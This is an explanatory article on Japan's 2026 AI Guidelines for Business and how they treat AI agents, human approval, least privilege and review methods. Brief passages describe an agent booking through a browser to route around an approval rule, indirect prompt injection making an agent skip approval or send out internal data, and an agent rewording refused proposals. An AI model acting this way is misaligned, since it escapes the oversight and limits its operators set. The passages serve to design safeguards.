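# Japan's 2026 guidelines on AI agents and human decisions

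## What are Japan's AI guidelines for business, and what do they count as an AI agent?

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are the government's voluntary guidance for organisations that build, sell or use AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) presented a draft revision on 16 February 2026. In the draft, they added AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, and asked companies to build human judgment into such systems. The ministries published the revision as Version 1.2 on 31 March 2026.

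### Three sets of guidance become one

Japan's ministries wrote about AI for years before they had a single set of guidelines. In April 2016, Japan proposed principles for AI research and development to the G7's technology ministers in Takamatsu. Three domestic documents followed, and Iino (飯野, 2024) gives their dates in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a set of METI slides. MIC issued its AI R&D Guidelines, with principles for developers, in July 2017 and its AI Utilization Guidelines, with principles for users, in August 2019. METI published version 1.1 of its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles in January 2022. These covered how a company should organise itself to follow such principles, using invented companies as examples.

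The two ministries merged the three into Version 1.0 in April 2024, and their *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0”* (2024) is dated 19 April. They released Version 1.01 (*AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.01版）*, 2024) on 22 November 2024 and Version 1.1 (*AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）*, 2025) on 28 March 2025. The current text, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), came out a year later.

According to the ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026), MIC's two earlier guidelines went into the shared principles and the advice for each type of company, while METI's became the framework for the part on internal governance. About 100 experts contributed, including company representatives, researchers and consumer groups, and the ministries also took public comments.

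### Why goals and not rules

In the preface to Version 1.2 the two ministries give three reasons for preferring voluntary goals to detailed rules:

- Japan is losing workers as its birthrate falls and its population ages, and people see AI as part of the remedy.
- Laws take time to write and enforce, and AI technology moves faster and in more complicated ways than that process can follow.
- Rules that spell out detailed obligations might inhibit innovation.

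The ministries chose soft law, official guidance that carries no legal obligation or penalty of its own. They state the goals, and each company works out how to reach them.

The first reason explains why Japan wants AI to be used, but a government could want that and still legislate. (Japan did pass a framework law in 2025, the AI Promotion Act, though it sets no penalties for companies.) The third is a prediction, which the ministries themselves qualify with "might". The second is the strongest reason in the case of agents. Matsushita (松下), in *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, a report for the Japanese information-policy foundation JIPDEC, dates the release of Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a web browser, to January 2025. That was nine months after Version 1.0, so a detailed statute from the spring of 2024 could easily have missed such products. But soft law was slow here too. Version 1.1 came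 out two months after Operator with no definition of an agent, and companies waited another year for one.

The ministries also ask companies to take a risk-based approach, which means matching their effort to the size and likelihood of possible harm. They warn in the appendix to Version 1.2, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）* (2026), that refusing to use AI until the risk is zero is itself a risk.

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" because they intend to keep revising them, definitions included, as AI and the international discussion of it change. They borrow the idea from what they call agile governance, a loop in which an organisation analyses its risks, sets goals, designs a system, runs it, evaluates the results and starts again. They recommend the same loop to companies. In a July 2025 METI presentation, *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, Nagano (永野, 2025) put the pace at one or two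 updates a year, with no fixed frequency.

Version 1.2 came from a single update. MIC's *令和７年度 今後の活動スケジュール* (2026), the timetable for the work, shows that officials skipped an interim update and saved the changes for the end of the fiscal year in March. Two expert bodies, MIC's AI Governance Review Panel and a study group at METI, discuss each revision. MIC's *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回） 議事概要* (2026), the minutes of the review panel's February meeting, lists 23 members present. Because the guidelines keep changing, a company that refers to them in a contract or policy would do well to name the version.

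### What the text contains

The main part, 41 pages in the English translation, covers the "why" and the "what". The why consists of three values that the ministries took from the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI of March 2019: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The what consists of ten common principles. Each company should carry out seven of them by itself:

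1. human-centric AI
2. safety
3. fairness
4. privacy protection
5. security
6. transparency
7. accountability

The other three are education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation, which companies should pursue together with the rest of society.

The appendix explains how to reach the guidelines' goals. It is much longer than the main part, at more than 190 pages, not counting three supplements available only in Japanese, which include a checklist, a worksheet and a comparison with foreign guidelines. In the appendix, the ministries describe typical AI systems, list benefits and risks, and suggest methods. They also include accounts by ten companies and the city of Kobe of how they govern their own AI, as the ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) shows. Companies don't have to follow the whole appendix; the ministries present it as one way of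 reaching the goals and let each company choose which parts to use. The main part does little more than define agents, so most of the guidance on them is in the appendix.

The ministries sort organisations into three roles throughout the guidelines. An *AI developer* builds AI models and systems. An *AI provider* puts an AI system into a product, a service or a business process and offers it to others. An *AI business user* uses such a system or service in its work. The roles apply to public bodies as well as private firms. The guidelines don't cover people who use AI outside business or those who only supply data.

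The roles describe activities, so one organisation can hold several. In the ministries' example, Company Y develops a model, and Company X builds it into a service that lets customers make their own agents, which makes X a provider. Company Q, a software firm, is a business user when it uses X's service to lay out a workflow and build an agent specialised for a certain kind of work. Q becomes a provider too when it offers the finished agent to its own customers as a service and takes on its maintenance and operation. Q then has to read the advice for both roles, even though it has built only one agent.

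### From a chatbot to an agent

The appendix also gives examples of systems that only answer and systems that act. Company B has a conversational assistant for its staff. An employee types a question or an instruction, and the assistant returns an answer, a translation or program code. The employee then takes any further action.

Airline G offers a software agent that books travel. Suppose a customer's *goal* is three warm days in November below a certain price. The agent's *plan* is to find destinations that fit, see which flights have free seats, choose one and book it. Its *tools* are the airline's internal systems and outside booking systems, which it queries through the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The *action* is confirming the booking. The ministries contrast this with older airline software that answers common questions or helps a customer through a booking. They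 say the new part is that the agent can check seats, select the flight and complete the reservation in one run.

Matsushita describes the change as a move from using AI to entrusting things to it. Matsushita also adds memory to planning and tool use as a typical feature of agents. An agent that remembers a customer's earlier trips can guess what the customer will want next time, but it may also act on preferences the customer no longer has.

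The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If Company B's assistant makes a mistake, an employee may notice the error in the text before anyone relies on it. An agent may have already acted on its mistake by the time a person sees it. The ministries mention unwanted orders and deleted files among the risks of agents.

### The definitions

Version 1.2 is the first edition to define AI agents and physical AI, as Matsushita notes. METI's *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026), the minutes of its study group's 10 February meeting, record a suggestion to mention agents now but delay defining them until the following year or later.

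The provisional English translation of the guidelines defines an AI agent as an "AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". For reference, the ministries also include the definition from ISO/IEC 22989:2022, an international standard for AI vocabulary, which describes an agent as an "automated entity" that senses its environment, responds to it and takes actions in pursuit of its goals. The two definitions are similar, but the Japanese one covers only "AI systems", a term the ministries reserve for systems whose software has a learning function. On a loose reading, a thermostat without a learning function could meet the ISO definition, since it senses the temperature and acts to reach a target, but it would not meet the Japanese one.

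A system seems to need little autonomy to count as an agent. In a footnote, the ministries explain that "autonomously" covers systems with a certain degree of autonomy as well as highly autonomous ones. They set no minimum number of steps and do not require that the system can spend money or change records. The appendix counts both Company Q's product, which follows a workflow that people laid out in advance, and airline G's, which has more to decide, as agents. The definition does not settle borderline cases, such as a chatbot that looks things up on the web before it answers. This is probably tolerable in voluntary guidance, where the effort should depend on the risk and not on the label, but it would be a serious gap in a law with penalties.

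In a second footnote, the ministries define *agentic AI* as a goal-driven system that makes decisions and acts by using several AI agents. Many writers use the term more broadly, for anything an agent does. MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), a discussion paper from the previous December, glossed *agentic AI* as "multi-AI agent". In the appendix, the ministries note a separate danger with such systems, that an AI which connects to other AIs over the internet might get out of control even if its owner understands the one agent it bought.

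The guidelines use the term *physical AI* for AI that acts on the physical world. Such a system takes in information through sensors, processes it with an AI model, works out for itself how to achieve an objective humans have set, and acts "without human intervention". The appendix gives the examples of a car that plans and drives its own route to a destination and a warehouse robot that chooses its path as conditions change, unlike older automatic carts, which kept to a fixed route.

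Both examples would also fit the definition of an AI agent, so the categories overlap. Read literally, the last words of the definition would exclude a robot that waits for a person's approval before it moves. The ministries can hardly have intended that, since their revision asks companies to build in human judgment.

### Terms for keeping a person involved

*Human in the loop* is a design in which a person must make a judgment or give approval before the system continues. The airline's agent would have a human in the loop if it made an *approval request*, which means stopping before the booking, showing the flight and the price, and waiting for a yes.

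*Least privilege* is an older computer security principle that a program should have only the access and powers its task needs. A booking agent, for example, needs to read seat availability and create reservations, but not to open staff records or issue refunds. If it lacks the power to do those last two things, neither a malfunction nor an attacker can make it do them. METI's study group heard a proposal to add this principle to the guidelines, along with running agents in a separate environment, because agents keep executing steps with no person involved.

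*Automation bias* is people's tendency to trust an automated system's output more than they should. Matsushita traces the idea to aviation research in the 1980s. It matters for approval requests because a customer who has seen the agent choose well nineteen times may approve the twentieth booking without reading it. To counter this bias, the ministries suggest in a footnote to Version 1.2 training people in what AI can and cannot do, and having whoever approves an AI's judgment first think independently about the reasons for approving it.

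## What did the February 2026 draft say about human decisions, and what was published in March?

In the February draft, the two ministries asked companies to build in a mechanism that makes human judgment mandatory. The wording is softer in a lawyer's English summary of Version 1.2, where the mechanism should "incorporate" human judgment. The two phrases describe different designs, and officials had proposed a third, more specific design in December 2025.

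### October to December 2025

MIC officials asked members of the review panel for comments between 15 and 31 October 2025, and quoted some of the replies in their discussion paper of 2 December. One member complained that everyone was talking about AI agents but the term did not appear in the guidelines. This was a slight exaggeration, since Version 1.1 mentioned agents in a remark about productivity and in a footnote on how they could make some risks more complicated and serious. Another member wrote that an agent may buy or book something without its user knowing, especially when one person runs many agents at once.

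In the December paper, the officials set out definitions from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Accenture and proposed their own, which Version 1.2 kept. They also listed a dozen risks of agents and illustrated them with past incidents, some involving older technology. In one, a voice assistant ordered expensive goods after hearing a child at play, and news reports about it triggered similar orders elsewhere. An approval request before payment would probably have stopped most of these orders.

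One measure against these risks was human in the loop, which the officials summarized as requiring human approval for high-risk operations (高リスク操作は人間承認を必須化). This is the earliest version of the phrase that the ministries put in the February draft.

The panel discussed the paper the same day. According to the minutes, MIC's *AIガバナンス検討会（第28回）議事概要* (2025), a member named Hayashi asked whether people still had the final say over agents. Hayashi also worried that when an AI makes detailed proposals and a person merely approves them, the approval could become a formality, because the AI would already have narrowed the options and supplied the reasons.

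Fujimoto, the MIC official who answered for the panel's secretariat, said the drafters would for now treat agents as systems that get their goals from people and have autonomy only over the means. Fujimoto added that this might change once many agents work together, since one AI could then alter another's goal. Fujimoto also thought it important to build human judgment into the system for major decisions, such as those that affect a person's property or life. But asking people too often would defeat the purpose of using AI, and Fujimoto hoped to mention this balance in the guidelines.

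Other comments from December have close matches in the published text, though the minutes don't prove that one led to the other:

- Yamada pointed out that a mistaken order fitted none of the listed risks. Nobody has to intend harm for it to happen; the AI simply hallucinates while carrying out a task, and Yamada expected this to be the most common problem of all. In the appendix to Version 1.2, the two ministries put unwanted orders and deleted files under wrong output from hallucination.
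- Sakuma brought up EchoLeak, a vulnerability reported in June 2025 that let an AI pick up malicious instructions without anyone clicking on a link. The appendix now has a warning that attackers could manipulate an agent into sending a company's internal data outside.
- Takizawa described a different failure, in which an agent delivers roughly the right result by a route its user never intended. Takizawa wanted "minimal human involvement" in the definition of agentic AI for this reason. The ministries chose to define it by the use of several agents instead.

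Takizawa's case raises a problem for approval requests. If the agent shows only the final action, the person who approves it may never learn how the agent arrived at it.

### The draft of 16 February

The ministries presented the draft to the review panel as a set of slides, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和7年度更新内容（案）* (2026). Panel members also received full drafts of the main part, the appendix and a new handbook for companies. MIC's minutes of the meeting, *AIガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026), list all three as "members only". The well-known phrase about mandatory human judgment comes from one line of a summary, which outsiders could not check against the draft guidelines.

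The secretariat told the panel that it had considered more than 150 comments and other submissions. Hirano, who chairs the panel, said that the secretariat and the chair had discussed whether to cover agents and physical AI at all, and saw support for the decision in a survey of businesses. In it, 33% of respondents said they used advanced AI and another 39% were considering it. (The survey went to members of IT industry associations, who are presumably keener on AI than most.)

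On a single slide, the ministries listed five kinds of additions on agents and physical AI:

- **Definitions.** The definition of an agent was the one from December. The ministries defined physical AI as a system that takes in information through sensors, works out the best way to reach a set objective, and acts on the real world through actuators such as motors.
- **Benefits.** Agents can work across several systems and make coordination, analysis and decision-making more efficient. Physical AI can make up for a shortage of workers, improve safety and help with nursing care and daily life.
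- **Risks.** Autonomous systems may malfunction, offer attackers more targets and more methods, and be hard to maintain because they are complicated. Systems with cameras may also invade people's privacy.
- **Points to heed.** Companies should build a mechanism that makes human judgment mandatory (人間の判断を必須化する仕組み), set least privilege, and take care of data that remains in hardware. The last of these would matter, for example, when a company sells a used robot that still holds images of its former workplace.
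- **Example systems.** These included a travel-booking agent, a mobile robot and a service for making agents.

The ministries gave human judgment half a line in a 13-page set of slides and did not say which judgments they meant. The slides no longer included the December wording "high-risk operations". Read literally, the line would mean that a person decides everything, even which search result the agent opens first. The officials can't have wanted that, given what Fujimoto had said about asking people too often, and the full draft may well have been more precise.

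The advice also moved to a less prominent place. In December the officials had planned to add measures for agents to Parts 3 to 5 of the main part, which address developers, providers and business users in turn, and to the matching appendices. By February they planned to put only the definitions in the main part and the rest in the appendices. They explained to the panel that they were still sorting out the material. Takagi, a panel member, asked them to say so somewhere in the guidelines so that readers would not misunderstand, and Hirano agreed.

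Putting the advice in the appendix gives it less weight, since companies can choose which parts of the appendix to use. A manager who reads only the main part will learn what an agent is, but not that the ministries recommend a human decision before the agent acts.

### How autonomous is an agent?

The panel's liveliest exchange about agents in February was over the word "autonomously" in the definition. Nakagawa objected to treating autonomy as something that a system either has or lacks, and described a scale from systems that depart only slightly from complete human control to highly autonomous systems that act with self-awareness. Nakagawa saw agency as a matter of degree too, but with several dimensions. For example, a system might be free to choose its own steps but have very few tools to carry them out.

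Hirano agreed that the point was important and described a gradual shift from "automation" to "autonomy". Hirano gave weapons as an example, saying that fully autonomous ones did not yet exist but that some close-combat systems already intercepted an enemy missile automatically once it came within a certain distance. Humans control everything such a system does except that one narrow task.

Nakagawa then asked again for the guidelines to reflect this. Hirano suggested adding a note instead of changing the text, and Fujimoto said this was feasible. This request led to the footnote in Version 1.2 that extends "autonomously" to less autonomous systems.

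The footnote treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which removes the apparent contradiction in asking an autonomous system to wait for a person. An agent that stops for approval before it pays is less autonomous than one that doesn't, but it is still an agent. The ministries adopted only part of Nakagawa's idea, however. They accept that there is a range but don't divide it into levels, so a company can't look up how much human judgment goes with a given degree of autonomy. They also left out the point about several dimensions, although a company deciding where to put a person would want to know both how freely its agent plans and how much damage it can do.

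### The March meeting and publication

On 12 March 2026 the review panel met jointly with the AI Network Society Promotion Council, a broader MIC advisory body. The minutes, MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第32回）AIガバナンス検討会（第30回）合同会議 議事概要* (2026), list full drafts of the main part and the appendix among the meeting papers, no longer marked "members only".

Several speakers said AI's role was growing from assistance to partly or fully autonomous decisions. Sudo, who chairs the council, concluded that they still had to work out where human in the loop belongs as AI becomes more advanced. Sudo said both companies and users could suffer without proper guidance on it, and, less than three weeks before publication, called it an important task for the following fiscal year.

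As a reference for the next round of revisions, Nakagawa recommended a February OECD report on how to tell AI agents from agentic AI. In Nakagawa's summary, an agent pursues an individual goal with some autonomy, while agentic AI breaks a large goal into smaller ones and combines several agents to reach them.

Nakagawa also described a transition in which people, single agents and groups of agents work side by side in changing proportions. A self-driving car, for example, now meets mostly human drivers but may one day meet hardly any. Nakagawa wanted the guidelines to raise the question of what each phase requires. Sudo asked the secretariat to take this up the following year too.

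The members left the final text to Sudo and Hirano. Fujimoto said the officials would consider the day's comments, make any necessary changes and go through the government's procedures before publishing. They published Version 1.2 on 31 March.

### From "mandatory" to "incorporate"

Yuka Minoda, a lawyer at the Japanese firm Oh-Ebashi, summarised the new version in English in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026). Minoda writes that companies must pay attention to "implementing mechanisms that incorporate human judgment", to least privilege and to data left in hardware. The February slide lists the same three points in the same order, and only the verb in the first has changed.

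| | December 2025 | February 2026 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal | Same | Same, with a footnote on degrees of autonomy |
| Physical AI | Combines AI software with hardware to perceive, judge and act autonomously in the physical world | Works out the best way to reach a set objective and acts through actuators | Works out how to reach objectives "given by humans" and acts "without human intervention" |
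| Human decisions | Mandatory human approval for high-risk operations | A mechanism that makes human judgment mandatory | "Mechanisms that incorporate human judgment" (Minoda's English) |
| Access | Least-privilege design and tighter control of keys and credentials | Least-privilege settings | Least-privilege settings |

In the February line, "mandatory" means that the agent can't go on until a person has decided. The word doesn't require companies to adopt this mechanism, because the ministries listed it among points to heed in voluntary guidance.

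The two phrases allow different products. Under the February wording, the airline's booking agent has to request approval before every booking. A mechanism that only "incorporates" human judgment could also book the flight at once and give the customer an hour to cancel, or let an employee review a sample of bookings every evening. Those designs are quicker and may be sensible for cheap, refundable tickets, but they are much worse for anything the company can't undo.

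There is only thin evidence that the ministries deliberately softened the text, although they had the opportunity between 16 February and 31 March. Minoda was summarising and translating, and "incorporate" could stand for several Japanese verbs. The ministries' marked-up copy of the appendix shows changes since Version 1.1 of March 2025, so it can't show which were made after February. According to the minutes, nobody discussed the phrase on 12 March, and there is no official explanation for a change.

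Another possible explanation is that the February slide overstated the idea. When Fujimoto spoke to the panel in December, the verb was 組み込む, "to build in", which is close to Minoda's "incorporate", so the softer idea was there from the start. A company that wants to follow the guidelines would do best to use the December discussion to understand their purpose. That means a hard stop where a mistake could cause someone to lose their property or their life, and something lighter elsewhere.

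The definition of physical AI changed more clearly. The published definition added the phrases "given by humans" and "without human intervention", neither of which was on the February slide. Under the new wording, people set the objective but do not intervene in what follows. This matches Fujimoto's formula for agents, in which people set the goals and agents have autonomy over the means. Hirano mentioned on 12 March that the panel's chair and the secretariat had discussed this definition at length, and traced it to an older description of robots as machines that sense, think and act. That origin explains the definition's structure, but not the new words about humans.

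### Agents in the published appendix

Minoda cites Appendix 3, which is for AI developers, as the source of the advice on human judgment, and doesn't mention a list of decisions that the advice covers. In February the ministries had planned to add material on agents to the appendices for all three roles (developers, providers and business users). In December officials had assigned human approval to providers and business users, and Kozuka, a panel member, had pointed out that it means quite different things for each.

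The two ministries discuss agents in several parts of Appendix 1, which covers the benefits and risks of AI. They praise agents for automating "coordination, analysis and decision-making" that used to depend on people, and a few pages later they describe what may happen when nobody checks. The passage on benefits does not distinguish small decisions from large ones, though a reader could reconcile the two passages by automating only the small ones. The ministries' overview of the appendix is more one-sided. Its examples of benefits include an agent that runs a company's social media by itself, from posting to analysis, but it omits the advice on human judgment over agents, as did the draft overview of 12 March.

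The examples of agents also give companies little help in working out where a person comes in. Besides the airline's agent and the service for making agents, the ministries describe a sales agent at a Company Z that works around the clock, keeping track of potential customers, arranging meetings and sending personalised emails in one run. They don't mention a person's approval in any of the three descriptions. They describe the person's role much more clearly for a system that isn't an agent, an AI that highlights possible cancers during an endoscopy while the doctor looks at the image and decides.

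In a footnote to the risk of unwanted orders and deleted files, the ministries acknowledge that as agents become more autonomous, it is quite possible that human monitoring alone will struggle to keep up with fast interactions between AIs. They hope for new approaches, such as AI systems that monitor each other. Hayashi had raised a similar problem in February, saying that the guidelines treated monitoring as something people and organisations do periodically, through audits for example, whereas agents may need real-time technical monitoring that can cut them off. Fujimoto replied that this was connected to the question of who should be responsible for running an agent, which the secretariat still had to consider.

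The footnote limits what an approval request can achieve. Approval requests work when an agent takes a few important steps at human speed, such as booking a flight. If two companies' agents exchange hundreds of offers in a minute, a person can't judge each offer, but can set a price limit beforehand or approve the final contract.

The ministries recommend involving people, but in the same appendix they also warn of automation bias, which may cause that involvement to fail. They give hiring as an example of the bias.

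The other passages on agents are about security and maintenance. More connections give attackers more ways in, and agents that write code make it easier to produce malware. Complicated systems are also harder to repair. One footnote repeats the warning from Version 1.1 that agents could aggravate accidents, over-reliance and job losses.

### Older advice on human judgment

Human judgment was in the guidelines before agents were. It is part of the fairness principle, under the heading 人間の判断の介在, which means having human judgment come in between the AI's output and its use. The ministries explain in Appendix 3 that this should depend on the social context, on what people can reasonably expect, and on how seriously the decision affects the rights and interests of the person concerned. They name three situations that call for it:

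- The outcome is so uncertain that a statistical prediction is difficult.
- The decision has a serious effect on a person or group, so that they need a reason they can accept.
- The training data contains social bias that could lead to discrimination.

This wording is much more specific than "mechanisms that incorporate human judgment". A company can learn from it what to look for, and it lets a person decide both whether and how to use the AI's judgment.

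Appendix 3 contains other general advice that involves people. When a company uses AI to profile individuals in an area that matters to their rights, it should give them a chance to have a human judge their case. In elections and similar procedures, the ministries suggest that a human should make the final decision. Under safety, they recommend a fallback design, in which a system that runs into trouble switches to fixed rules or hands the final decision to a person. They also mention a kill switch for stopping a system that has done harm.

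The ministries did not present any of this advice as new in February, and all of it applies to agents because they are AI systems. An agent that rejects job applicants by itself would fall under the fairness advice even without a passage on agents. But the fairness advice concerns decisions that an AI makes about people. It hardly covers mistakes that treat nobody unfairly, such as deleting the wrong folder or booking a non-refundable flight for the wrong week. The safety advice is more relevant, but a fallback design only helps if the system notices that something is wrong, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not. The new line on agents fills this gap by calling for human judgment over actions, even when the agent detects no problem and nobody's rights are at stake.

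## Which decisions should an agent hand to a human, and how does the hand-over work?

The two ministries leave each company to decide when its agent should stop and ask a human. A company can decide partly by weighing the size and likelihood of possible harm, as in the guidelines' risk-based approach, and partly by looking at the specific action the agent is about to take. The government has written more concrete rules for its own staff, who began using agents in October 2026.

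### Choosing the decisions

The two ministries warn in the appendix that excessive precautions raise costs and reduce the benefits of AI. They also want companies to check that a precaution is feasible and to put limited resources where they do the most good. Each company should work out which risks need its attention, so an agent that asks permission for everything doesn't follow the guidelines any better than one that rarely asks.

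Multiplying a loss by its probability gives a rough measure of risk, but two risks with the same expected loss can need different responses. A 1% chance of losing ¥100,000 and a 50% chance of losing ¥2,000 both have an expected loss of ¥1,000. If an agent gets half its small purchases wrong, someone should repair it or switch it off, because approval requests would only make an employee do its work. Asking a human for approval makes much more sense when mistakes are rare and expensive.

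The size of a possible loss is also easier to estimate than its likelihood. A company can read the size from a price, or from the list of files an agent can delete. It can learn the likelihood only from records of the agent at work, which it doesn't have on the first day. So it makes sense to start with strict limits based on size and relax them as the records build up.

The size of a loss depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Restoring a deleted file from a backup takes minutes, while replacing one that had no backup may take months. Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. A customer who first reads the confirmation on the third day can't get a refund on a fare that was refundable for only 24 hours. Companies can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by moving files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. This may well be cheaper than asking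 a person each time.

An agent may also place an order, accept a contract or promise a customer a discount, and the other side may then rely on that commitment. Japan has not settled who is responsible for contracts that an agent concludes. A government expert panel discussed the question at its first meeting on 24 November 2026 and planned to decide on a basic approach to regulation by the end of the year, according to *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026), in the online newspaper 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun). For now, a company would be wise to assume that it may have to honour whatever its agent agrees to.

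Effects on other people's rights need a separate check, because they may not appear in the company's accounts. Suspending a customer's account costs the company almost nothing and takes one click to reverse, but the customer may need the account that day. The ministries ask companies to consider their own losses and also the risks to society and to everyone the AI may affect, directly or indirectly. The older fairness advice also calls for human judgment where a decision seriously affects someone.

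In the JIPDEC report, Matsushita writes that an agent may sort e-mail, arrange a schedule, search the web and complete a purchase, while its user sees only the result. The need for human approval can vary widely among these tasks, even within one product. Searching the web changes nothing, and sorting e-mail is harmless as long as the agent deletes nothing. Moving a meeting is easy to reverse but affects other people. A purchase spends money and commits the buyer. Setting the whole agent to always ask or never ask would be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

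The risk-based approach has no formula for combining the tests. A cautious company would hand the decision to a human if even one test gave a serious "yes". If it averaged the answers into a score, the agent could go ahead with a cheap and reversible action that does great harm to a stranger.

### Risk levels that look official

The appendix's passages on the risk-based approach and on what can go wrong with agents do not define low, medium and high risk levels. The ministries present the risks there as examples, some of them hypothetical, and say that the list is not exhaustive. In a footnote they describe the "prohibited AI" category of the EU's AI Act as foreign law that companies should keep in mind. A consultant's table of risk tiers can easily look like the ministries' own, so anyone who receives one should ask which page and version of the guidelines it comes from.

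The guidelines' treatment of risk may become more systematic. A working group has been reviewing the section on AI risks since August 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Over three meetings, it moved from a draft list of risks to drafts of a classification and the basic approach. The secretariat has not released its papers from any of the meetings, so nobody can yet check a risk tier against them. The classification could also sort risks by kind, such as privacy or security, rather than by severity.

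The government does have an official test for high-risk projects, but in a different document that applies to ministries and not to companies.

### From the proposal to the log

Designs differ, but a full approval request has these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed form, such as "book this flight, on this date, at this price". Nothing has happened yet.
2. A rule outside the AI model classifies the proposal. It can let the action through, hold it for a person or block it.
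3. If the rule holds the action, the software saves the proposal and doesn't contact the booking system. The agent may carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer.
4. The person sees what will happen and why the agent proposes it.
5. The person approves the action, edits it or refuses it.
6. The software carries out exactly what the person approved, and only once.
7. It logs the proposal, what the person saw, the answer, the time and the result.

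A time limit runs from the moment the software holds the action, and the company decides beforehand what happens if nobody answers.

The rule belongs outside the model because the model may misjudge whether it needs approval. The ministries note in the appendix that an AI's judgments may vary from one occasion to the next even when its standards stay the same, because its output is partly random. They also warn of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, such as a web page. An attacker could use this to make an agent skip the approval as easily as to make it buy something. A few lines of ordinary code that compare a price with a limit give the same result every time, and instructions on a web page can't change that result.

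But if the rule relies on the agent's description of a fare, it will let a booking through when the agent wrongly describes the fare as refundable. The software should therefore take the price and the refund conditions directly from the airline's system. The facts shown to the person should also come from the booking system, and the agent should supply only the reason for its proposal. That reason should mention the main alternatives and the steps that led to the proposal.

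If a customer edits a proposal, the software has to send it through the rule again, because a change such as a new return date may also change the fare. Approval should lapse if the price rises before the booking goes through. After a refusal, the software should stop the agent from repeatedly submitting the same proposal in slightly different words to get the person to give in.

Doing nothing is usually the safest default when time runs out, but it is the wrong one if waiting causes harm, as when a flight has been cancelled and the last seats that evening are selling quickly. The request could then go to a second person, or the company could authorise one limited action in advance, such as reserving a seat without paying for it. The company shouldn't treat silence as approval for an irreversible act, because the request would then provide no protection when the approver is ill.

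### Asking first, checking a sample and reading the log

An approval request is the only form of human review that can stop a particular mistake before it has any effect. It also takes the most time, because a person has to deal with every request and the work waits until they do.

In a sampled review, the agent acts at once and a person later examines some of its actions. This method would suit the sales agent in the ministries' Company Z, which sends personalised e-mails around the clock. Suppose it sends 400 e-mails a day, four of them with a wrong price, and an employee reads 20 at random each day. The employee has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the four on any day. After five days the chance rises to 64%, but by then 20 customers have received a wrong price. Sampling can't protect each customer, but it can reveal a recurring fault and show roughly how often the agent errs,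 which helps a company decide whether to relax the agent's limits.

A log check comes later still, when someone reads the record after a complaint or reviews it monthly for anything odd. It takes little effort and may be the only way to find out what an agent did and who approved it. If money has already left the account, a log check can at most help recover it.

The methods work well together. A company might require approval for contracts, check a sample of routine e-mails and log everything, including web searches, which nobody would want to approve one by one.

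Unlike all of these, an emergency stop interrupts an agent that has already started. On 30 October 2026, officials gave the review panel a proposal that included stopping agents when anomalies occur and limiting them to the permissions they need, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). They want to group such measures by developer, provider and user in the March 2027 update.

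### Why the agent also needs limited powers

An approval request works only if the agent has no other way to act. If the airline's software holds every booking for approval, but the agent can also open a web browser in which the customer's credit card is saved, the agent could buy the ticket on a travel site without approval. It might do this without any bad intention, because the usual route returned an error.

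Least privilege closes that route by giving the agent an account that can only read fares and submit proposals. The approval software keeps the booking password and uses it only after a person approves the proposal. A payment card with a low limit would add a further barrier, because the bank would decline any larger charge even if the airline's own rule failed.

Japan's Digital Agency, which is in charge of the government's digital systems, proposed similar protection for ministries in *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026), a set of slides dated 10 March. It wanted to give as few powers as possible to the orchestrator, the software that operates the AI model and the systems connected to it. It also advised against writing secret access keys into the model's standing instructions, because an attacker might get the model to reveal them.

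However, limiting an agent's powers can't replace human approval. A booking agent needs some way to make a booking, and booking the wrong week requires the same powers as booking the right one.

### A worked example: three days in the warm

The ministries give no amounts for airline G's booking agent, so the figures here are invented. A customer in Tokyo wants three warm days in November and will pay up to ¥60,000 for the flights. The agent may search freely and book refundable fares up to a total of ¥40,000 per trip, and it has to ask before doing anything else. It finds three suitable fares to Okinawa.

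| Proposed action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Search for flights and free seats | The agent goes ahead |
| Book a refundable fare at ¥38,000 | The agent books and immediately tells the customer the refund deadline |
| Book a refundable fare with better times at ¥47,000 | The agent asks, because the price is over the limit |
| Book a non-refundable fare at ¥26,000 | The agent asks, because the customer can't get the money back |
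| Add a friend to the booking | The agent asks, because it would pass on the friend's personal details |
| Cancel an earlier booking | The agent asks, because the old fare may no longer be available |
| Anything the rule doesn't recognise | The agent asks |

A small calculation shows why the cheapest fare needs approval and a dearer one doesn't. Asking is worthwhile if

*p × c × L > a*

where *p* is the chance that the proposed booking is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong bookings that the customer would catch when asked, *L* is the money lost for good if a wrong booking goes through, and *a* is the cost of asking. Suppose that 2% of proposals are wrong and the customer would catch half of them. (Whether people really catch that many is a separate question.) Reading a request takes two minutes, which at ¥1,500 an hour costs ¥50. Asking then pays off once *L* is above ¥5,000.

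For the non-refundable fare, *L* is the full ¥26,000. Asking saves ¥260 on average and costs ¥50, so the agent should ask.

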